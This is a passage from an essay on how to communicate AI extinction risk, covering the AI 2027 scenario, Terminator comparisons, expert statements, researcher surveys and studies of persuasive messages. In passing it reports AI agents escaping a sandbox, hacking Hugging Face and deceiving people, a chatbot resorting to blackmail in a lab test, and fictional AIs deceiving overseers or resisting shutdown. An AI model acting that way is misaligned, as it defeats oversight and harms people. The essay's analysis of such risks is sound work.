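Unlike a comparison, a scenario describes a whole sequence of events. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025). It begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. A fictional American company called OpenBrain then trains a series of systems named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which helps build the next, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up and considers stealing them. The story has two endings, a more hopeful one in which people slow down and one in which they race.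 By 2035 in the race ending, humans survive only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank. Offices are filled with creatures that resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves, and they excitedly approve of everything the machines do.

This shows a listener how companies and chatbots could lead to the end of humanity, which the four-sentence pitch leaves out. Many people put the chance of extinction at zero because they can't picture how it would happen. One story they can't easily dismiss is a fair reason to raise that number.

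It can also raise it too far. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared a great deal about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely. In general,

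P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and since the last term is at most 1, adding B can only lower the probability or leave it where it was. People who judge otherwise are committing the conjunction fallacy. They seem to be judging how well the description fits, and a detail can improve the fit while making the whole thing less likely.

The same thing can happen with AI. "An American company, afraid of losing to a Chinese one, will build an AI that deceives its overseers, and by 2040 it will have killed everyone" sounds more believable than "AI will kill everyone by 2040" because it provides a motive and a culprit. But it can't be more probable, because it describes one way in which the shorter prediction could come true.

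The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, was reminded of Linda when he read the story. He called it masterful at making a nightmare vivid and "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis. To show how unlikely it was, he supposed that it needed eight independent things to happen and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

As with Carlsmith's premises, the total depends heavily on the figure for each step. If each were 80%, the total would be 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since a company that had built Agent-1 would find Agent-2 easier to build. Marcus also says that a delay in one step would delay all the later ones, but a disaster would still be serious if it came ten years later.

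Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that every added claim makes the story less likely and that the chance of exactly these events is extremely small. But he expects what really happens to be broadly similar. If there are many routes to disaster, as Soares argues, we can infer little about the total risk from the chance of a single story.

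*AI 2027* gives several reasons for including so much detail. Its team found that claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, and wanted to make predictions that people could check years later. They also wanted to notice things they would otherwise have missed. Kokotajlo's favourite example in jasmi.news comes from a war game the team played while writing. Somebody suggested using very capable AI to build a working lie detector, which nobody on the team had been thinking about before. China and the United States could then check whether each other's leaders were keeping a treaty, and the president could test his own staff for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

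The detail was also meant to provoke disagreement. According to Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more entertaining, the team hoped that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own version. Lunt quotes this in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and offers his own version. He had been looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised it wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. A contest for rival scenarios was less successful, attracting about 15 entries, most of them poor.

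These purposes suit readers who will argue with the story or look up the research behind it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that a lot of people had missed the research supplements, and that without them the scenario was only a "cool story". A newcomer who reads it once will probably take in only the story.

The date in the title causes a separate problem. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 55% over later years, with no year likelier than 2027. They then think there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2027, and their median falls after 2029. Few people who hear "AI 2027" will understand the date as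 only the most likely year, and if 2027 passes without a catastrophe, many will think that the warning was false. Kokotajlo expects "a mess" that year, when people criticise whatever the team got wrong.

Marcus shares much of the team's concern that nobody is ready for such machines, but he worries that the story makes superintelligence look imminent and unstoppable. He thinks this helps AI companies raise money, and that the plot about China encourages both governments to go faster. In the interview, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether stories like his could also teach AI systems to behave badly, since the systems learn from text on the internet. Kokotajlo compared this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, and said that you should take them out but still shouldn't get on the rocket.

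### "So it's like *The Terminator*?"

Many people who work on AI risk dread this question. When the journalist Matthew Yglesias put it to Kelsey Piper on a podcast, she said the risk didn't look much like the film. She thought stories about robots that hate humanity and come to shoot us had damaged the work on AI risk, because people who picture such robots find the whole subject ridiculous. On this view, the film's images do harm even when listeners remember them fondly, because listeners then think of the danger as entertainment.

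The pseudonymous writer skluug responded in 2022 that the right answer to Yglesias would have been yes, that might actually happen, apart from the time travel. Yglesias came to agree in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He says that AI alignment plays a major role in the first two films, though most people only remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. In the films' backstory, the American military hands its defences to a computer system called Skynet, panics when it becomes self-aware, and tries to switch it off, and Skynet fights back. This is the argument about the off switch, which millions of people have already seen on film.

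*KISS AI Safety* takes the same side. It argues that advocates treat the film as an embarrassment when they could be using it, because the public already has the right idea and a speaker only has to correct a few details. For example, the speaker could explain that there wouldn't be robot skeletons and that the machines would probably make a supervirus.

That correction changes the weapon but leaves a more serious mistake, the idea that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, as Skynet does. Russell complained to the senators that *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and a recent *Mission: Impossible* film all lead people to worry about machines unexpectedly becoming conscious. Someone who believes this can relax as long as computers don't seem conscious. The *Terminator* films also show humans holding out for years in a shooting war, which makes the enemy far weaker than the superintelligence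 that people like Yudkowsky fear.

Whether to accept the comparison to Skynet may depend on who is asking. One forum commenter thought it would put off engineers and policy staff, whose jobs reward being practical, and that these were the people who mattered most. Another suspected that insiders avoid it out of condescension. In this commenter's view, insiders know that AI doesn't work like Skynet, so they write 5,000 words that nobody outside the field can follow, and leave most people with a less accurate picture than the film would have.

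LawAI offers one piece of evidence that alarming images don't always help. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by stressing the horrible injuries these weapons cause, but a similar approach worked less well against "killer robots". The term's association with films might explain this, but so might the lack of real victims, since landmines had already harmed many people by the time of the campaign against them.

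Speakers can't keep science fiction films out of the conversation. Viewers in dial tests, who turn a dial to show their reaction as they watch a message, have brought up such films themselves. A speaker who is asked whether the risk is like one of these films could say, "It's like the part where they try to switch it off and it stops them. But a real AI wouldn't need to wake up or hate anybody, and you probably wouldn't see any robots."

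## Experts, probabilities and trust in the speaker

Listeners who can't judge the argument about AI can still ask who believes it, so many speakers cite worried experts instead of making the argument. The Center for AI Safety does this in its two-sentence pitch.

The Center for AI Safety organised the best-known expert warning about AI extinction risk, a one-sentence statement published in May 2023. It said that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind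 and Anthropic. In a forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the Center noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists philosophers, climate scientists and nuclear scientists among the signatories.

In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct statement would help. According to a news report reposted by techyes, the organisers kept the statement to 22 words for a more practical reason, to avoid disagreement among the signatories.

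The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so a person who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign it, as can a company head who intends to keep building AI and a professor who wants him to stop. It also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so readers learn only that serious people fear it. Nuclear war and pandemics don't need that explanation, because people already know roughly how bombs and viruses kill.

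The Center said it hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming odd. A list of famous names is well suited to that, but less good at convincing someone who wants to know the reasons for concern.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and well-known teacher of machine learning, was one of those people. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter published the following week, he wrote that he really respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI brings other risks, such as bias, inaccurate outputs and lost jobs. Because of the signatures, he felt obliged to keep an open mind and planned to ask people who might be able to explain the danger, but the signatures themselves gave him no explanation.

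Ng cited experts of his own, including Chris Manning, who thinks a large, quiet majority of AI researchers are busy building useful software and don't share the fears of the "loud AI Safety crowd". A listener who has heard both Hinton and Ng may want to know how many researchers are on each side.

### How researchers' guesses become "14%"

AI Impacts, a research group, has several times since 2016 surveyed researchers who had published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

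Ten invented answers, in per cent, show how the two can be so far apart:

0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 17, 40, 80

The median of these ten figures is 5 and the mean is 16.2. Seven of the ten people gave a figure below the mean, and the most pessimistic person's figure makes up almost half of the total. Without her figure, the mean drops to 9.1 and the median stays at 5.

The campaign group PauseAI uses a mean in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, reporting that AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance that superintelligent AI will lead to very bad outcomes such as human extinction. PauseAI then asks readers whether they would board a test flight of a new plane if aircraft engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. The figure seems to come from the 2022 round of the survey, in which AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people,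 which is a demanding standard but not the same as superintelligence.

Most people will take "on average" to mean that a typical researcher believes 14%, but a typical researcher gave a much lower number. The mean is still legitimate, because someone who doesn't know which researcher to trust, and so weights them all equally, should take it as her own probability. The median doesn't show how high the highest answers are. In the invented group, it would still be 5 if the three gloomiest people had all answered 100. When people disagree this much, neither figure alone describes their views well.

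The plane comparison has separate problems. Aircraft engineers can test the wings and engines and look up how earlier planes performed, whereas AI researchers are guessing about machines that don't exist yet. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The comparison is also too mild in one respect, because people can choose not to board a plane but can't opt out of the risk from AI.

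PauseAI could make the same point with the median of 5% instead of 14%, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The median would also give critics less to attack.

### The newer survey, and a sentence that would hold up

AI Impacts published another round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less, according to figures discussed in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

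The median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, so a campaigner who said that researchers' fear had doubled would probably be overstating the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when the median is near the boundary between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, a few changed answers can double it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions that one of the four versions of the question in 2023 had already produced a median of 10%.

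The bigger weakness is that only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the newer survey replied. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) reports a 15% response rate for the 2023 round, and a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened it. In reply to a related complaint, AI Impacts pointed out that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the final page. So the questions didn't drive many people away, but that figure doesn't show who ignored the invitation. With one in ten replying, the share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, though neither extreme is likely.

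Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the newer survey, researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about such framing effects. Wording has made less difference to the extinction questions, and all four versions asked in 2023 had similar medians. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* still object that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea.

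It's also unclear how much building AI teaches people about the risk of extinction. For example, most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". People who work on the risk full time give higher probabilities, with a median of 25% among 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting on existential risks. But many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may not regard it as the main problem. In the newer AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. When a different group asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, 3% named existential risk.

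A speaker who wants a sentence that is both plain and accurate could say:

> About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in late 2024 said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power.

The words "who answered" matter, and so does the second outcome, which speakers often leave out. If the listener asks about the others, the speaker can add that a quarter said 1% or less and that most of the people contacted didn't reply.

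Other 10% figures are easy to confuse with this one. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe without further action, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that people would find risks at that level intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. But a "catastrophe" in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

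### "If they believe it, why are they building it?"

A speaker who cites the heads of AI companies will be asked why those people are still building AI. The listener is reasoning that anyone who really thought a product might kill everyone would stop making it.

One explanation is that the fear is marketing. Journalists raised this as soon as the 2023 statement appeared, as in the Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). A company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning may also distract regulators. Ng cited an article in *The Atlantic* that called AI doomerism "a decoy", and added that regulators who spend their time keeping AI away from nuclear weapons aren't spending it on data privacy or antitrust, where their attention would cost the companies money.

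A marketing motive explains why a company might tolerate talk of extinction, but not why people warned of it when they had nothing to sell. I. J. Good came to suspect that machines would cause human extinction decades before chatbots were sold. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI's builders sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", International Business Times Australia reported. He said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. If he is right, executives are hiding the fear they are supposedly using as marketing, but outsiders can't check what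 he heard.

Coxon's own explanation was that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Someone could be frightened and still carry on. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every company continues and 9.5% if only hers stops. She would be giving up her company to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. If she also believes her company is the most careful one, she may even think that stopping would increase the danger.

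Someone in her position should want all the companies to slow down together, and some leaders have asked for that. On 12 September 2026, about two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Altman agreed with him, and had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

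But the company head's reasoning depends on her guess about what stopping alone would achieve, and she has a great deal of money at stake. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. He told Reuters that they could simply stop, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Until somebody actually slows down, a company also gives up little by calling for everyone to do so.

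The strongest evidence that the fear is sincere comes from staff, who have less to gain from publicity than the companies do. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

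Some have also explained why they stay. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Irving compared the odds to a coin toss. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade admits that the group isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and a disproportionate number of them work on safety teams.

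Several explanations can be true at once. An engineer may be afraid while her employer races to build AI and its publicists use her fear. A speaker might answer the listener, "Some of the people building AI say they're scared, and that somebody else would build it if they didn't. You may think that's a bad excuse, but they can still be scared." Even proof that they were scared wouldn't show that they were right, so the listener still needs the argument that AI is dangerous, which the speaker skipped.

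### Who gets heard

For about a decade, wealthy donors funded efforts to persuade universities, think tanks and officials to take the danger seriously. By April 2026 campaigners were also paying people who make online videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The group also paid an established creator to work with it on a video, which got 1.6 million views.

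Established creators bring audiences that already trust them, but they may not share the campaign's view. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show, which got 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he takes the different views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions, which is probably one reason they trust him.

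Creators also depend on views. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic laboratory test in which a chatbot turned to blackmail, and hardly anyone watched it. Then he found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the paper, but a viewer who feels misled by it may also distrust the next warning, even if it comes from someone more careful.

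Opponents also attack the motives of people who warn about AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors include two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he sees "a real risk" that many people in the movement are "too cozy" with them.

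Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded Palisade, has practised explaining AI risk to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He tells them that he researches AI and thinks "we might all die", and he says they usually want to hear more. He described this to about a dozen video makers who had just finished a fellowship on AI, most of whom were new to the field's vocabulary. One of them, Janet Oganah, said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London, and about 70% of her TikTok audience are women.

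Others have suggested that listeners are put off because most of the people who warn about AI are nerdy white men, so others may conclude that people like themselves aren't worried. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the public about AI, replied that its surveys don't show the gender gap this would predict. If anything, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation or a pause.

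That counts against the idea that male messengers have left women unconcerned. But women might worry even more if they heard the warning from other women, and a poll comparing women's opinions with men's can't test that. Rethink Priorities' researcher agreed that the question was worth studying and said it would be fairly easy to run an experiment that gave people the same message from different messengers.

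## Tests of whether the case changes minds

Few people have run experiments on messages about AI risk. When a forum user called Yanni asked who was testing them, the person who replied could name only one study of the general public. Alexia Georgiadis ran it for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about such risks.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online, in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one media item, such as a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or a Vox article that makes the case in 500 words. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and ranked the events they thought could cause extinction in that time. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards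 or mentioned it for the first time.

Georgiadis's study had no control group that watched something else. People who answer a question about AI and extinction, watch a video about it and then get the same question again can guess which way their answer is supposed to change, and we don't know how much of the rise came from that. She also counted any rise in someone's estimate as a success and any fall as no effect, as a commenter pointed out. People rarely give the same number twice, so some would have counted as successes even after an unrelated video. Another commenter warned that the website she recruited from has unusually liberal and educated users.

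A CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning seemed to work best. One reader attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, the documentary maker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect. The ten items differed in length, speaker, format and argument, so the study can't show whether Hawking's reputation made the difference.

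### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young polled Americans to see whether the arguments the two of them found weakest would also fail with the public. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the poll small and scrappy, with no careful analysis or error checking. The first answers confused them so much that they ran four rounds, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main round.

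Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split that uneven would happen only about once in 80 tries. Grace attributes the drop to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in two later rounds without them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows what they were like. It answers the comparison of AI to a more intelligent species by objecting that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles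 but haven't clearly dominated them, an example that people new to the subject may remember more easily than the argument itself.

In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If the arguments had no effect, a gap that large between the shares raising and lowering their estimates would still appear roughly one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

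The results differed greatly depending on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers most, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers look more acceptable. To average the button answers, Grace used something like the geometric mean of each range, which for 5–25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%.

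Across all formats, the average estimate was 24% and the median 11%. A commenter doubted that people meant this, since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

Grace and Young also included a control argument. They introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* defended the participants by saying that it was a compelling argument about music. If participants read the question that way, the ratings don't show whether an argument persuaded anybody about extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and still cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

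The changes in the estimates put the arguments in roughly this order:

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest rise | AI gives some people the power to create a future most others would hate; AI speeds up other dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Middle | AI is like a more capable second species; capable machines pursue goals that conflict with ours; AI makes most decisions because it makes them better |
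| Near the bottom | Nobody understands how AI works inside; competition gets fiercer; AI's effects will be very large; the music argument |
| Last | Experts think there is a substantial risk |

The middle row is closest to the philosophical version. "Nobody understands how the machines work", the second sentence of the four-sentence pitch, resembles an argument near the bottom. But only about 45 people read each argument, so another poll might produce a different order. The published versions of all ten arguments are also short lists of abstract premises, so the poll compared ideas rather than plain and philosophical ways of expressing them.

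The argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised Grace because speakers rely heavily on it. A commenter noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. A participant who had started at 24% could reasonably lower her estimate on learning that experts were less worried than she was.

Another commenter suggested that future polls should follow each counterargument with a reply.

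### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

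About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The difference comes from the answer options. People chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares then treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median couldn't rise from 50% to anything less than 70%. Here are nine invented answers, already converted to midpoints:

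12.5, 12.5, 30, 30, **50**, 70, 70, 87.5, 97.5

The mean is a better guide than the median to how far the audience moved, because one person can shift the median a lot. Suppose the median is 50% and the mean is 51.1%. If the person in the middle moves up one range, perhaps by changing her estimate from 59% to 61%, the median rises to 70% but the mean rises only to 53.3%. In the real audience, 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

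People who had known less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups began with similar estimates, so the self-described experts hadn't simply started too high on the scale to move up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. But the 20% is two people, and the 60% of near-newcomers who moved up is nine people.

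This audience had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI might kill everyone, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the results exaggerate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure to give higher answers. They were also the speakers, and Soares had written a book arguing for the conclusion that the audience moved towards.

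The event still suggests that mentioning objections doesn't have to backfire if someone answers them. But it can't show whether people responded to the argument, to Soares himself or to Kestin's apparent fairness.

### Studies with a comparison group

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, did include a control group in her study, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to that group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. One covered only the dangers, another highlighted efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

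The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Because participants were randomly assigned their reading, these differences are much better evidence of the article's effect than a rise between two surveys of the same people. However, readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect.

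All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it the most, but the difference could be due to chance. A speaker who wants support for regulation may therefore not need to frighten people as much as possible.

Johanna tested only one article for each emotion, and Otto asked whether something else about the articles could explain the results. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Running 20 independent tests on noise gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

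The readings that Field gave AI experts hardly changed their concern. Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to get people to act.

### From "it might" to "it did"

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of scripts about AI risk in focus groups of conservative and liberal American men and women. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

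In the first round of dial tests, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. Both groups supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

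Before the August round, more details emerged about an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a security evaluation run by OpenAI, AI agents had escaped from their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), hacked into Hugging Face's systems and behaved deceptively.

Engagious replaced the warnings from company heads with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to conservatives as well as liberals.

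The firm had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, which may have disarmed some sceptics. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the old and new scripts, so we can't separate the effect of the incident from that of the other changes. It also doesn't report how many people took part. Focus groups are good for finding out why people react as they do, but they don't show how common a reaction is. Participants also hear one another, so one person's horror can influence how the others react.

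Still, there are good reasons an incident might work better than a warning from Altman. A listener who distrusts him can dismiss his stated fears, along with any prediction that an AI system might deceive people or escape from its makers. The Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss because it happened and she can look it up. It also rebuts the objection that such things happen only in films, and it is evidence against the idea that an AI system does only what somebody intended.

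Like the lying and cheating in laboratory tests, though, the incident doesn't show that AI will cause extinction. The agents could have acted as they did without the ability to defeat us or a lasting goal that conflicted with human survival. A sceptic might describe the incident as a poorly contained test of software built to be good at hacking, and the speaker would need the rest of the argument to reply.

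How much the incident should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much more likely it would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it weren't. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% estimate, or odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks a break-in like this is twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction, the odds become 2 to 19 and her estimate rises to about 9.5%. If she thinks careless companies would have such accidents either way, her estimate should barely change. Engagious didn't ask participants for estimates like these, so some may have become much more worried than the incident justified.

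### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these studies tested whether the plain or the philosophical version works better. In the pilot study that comes closest, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts about AI risk, then asked how reading it had affected their concern. He scored "less concerned" as −1, "no change" as 0, and "slightly", "moderately" and "much" more concerned as 1, 2 and 3.

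| Text | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 |
| Experts' warnings | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 |
| A child who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 |
| Literal goals and instrumental convergence | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 |

The story came first and the text closest to the philosophical version came last. But each text had only 25 readers, and differences this large would appear about 18% of the time even if all four texts were equally effective. The story also made a different case from the others, and people spent longest on it. The finding that 79% became more concerned is weak as well, because there was no control group, readers weren't asked how concerned they were beforehand, and they had three ways to answer "more concerned" but only one to answer "less".

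The losing text may not have been a fair example either. It says that humans assign goals to AI systems, which then take them literally, like a genie. This misrepresents training in the same way as the paperclip story. Yet in his own conversations, Wilson found that briefly explaining instrumental goals often worked on people who asked why a machine would turn malicious. The idea may be more useful as an answer to that question than as an opening.

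*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording while holding the content constant. In the study, 718 Americans were randomly assigned one of four packets of articles, about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest what to watch or buy. Each topic had one packet with human-like language and one without. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

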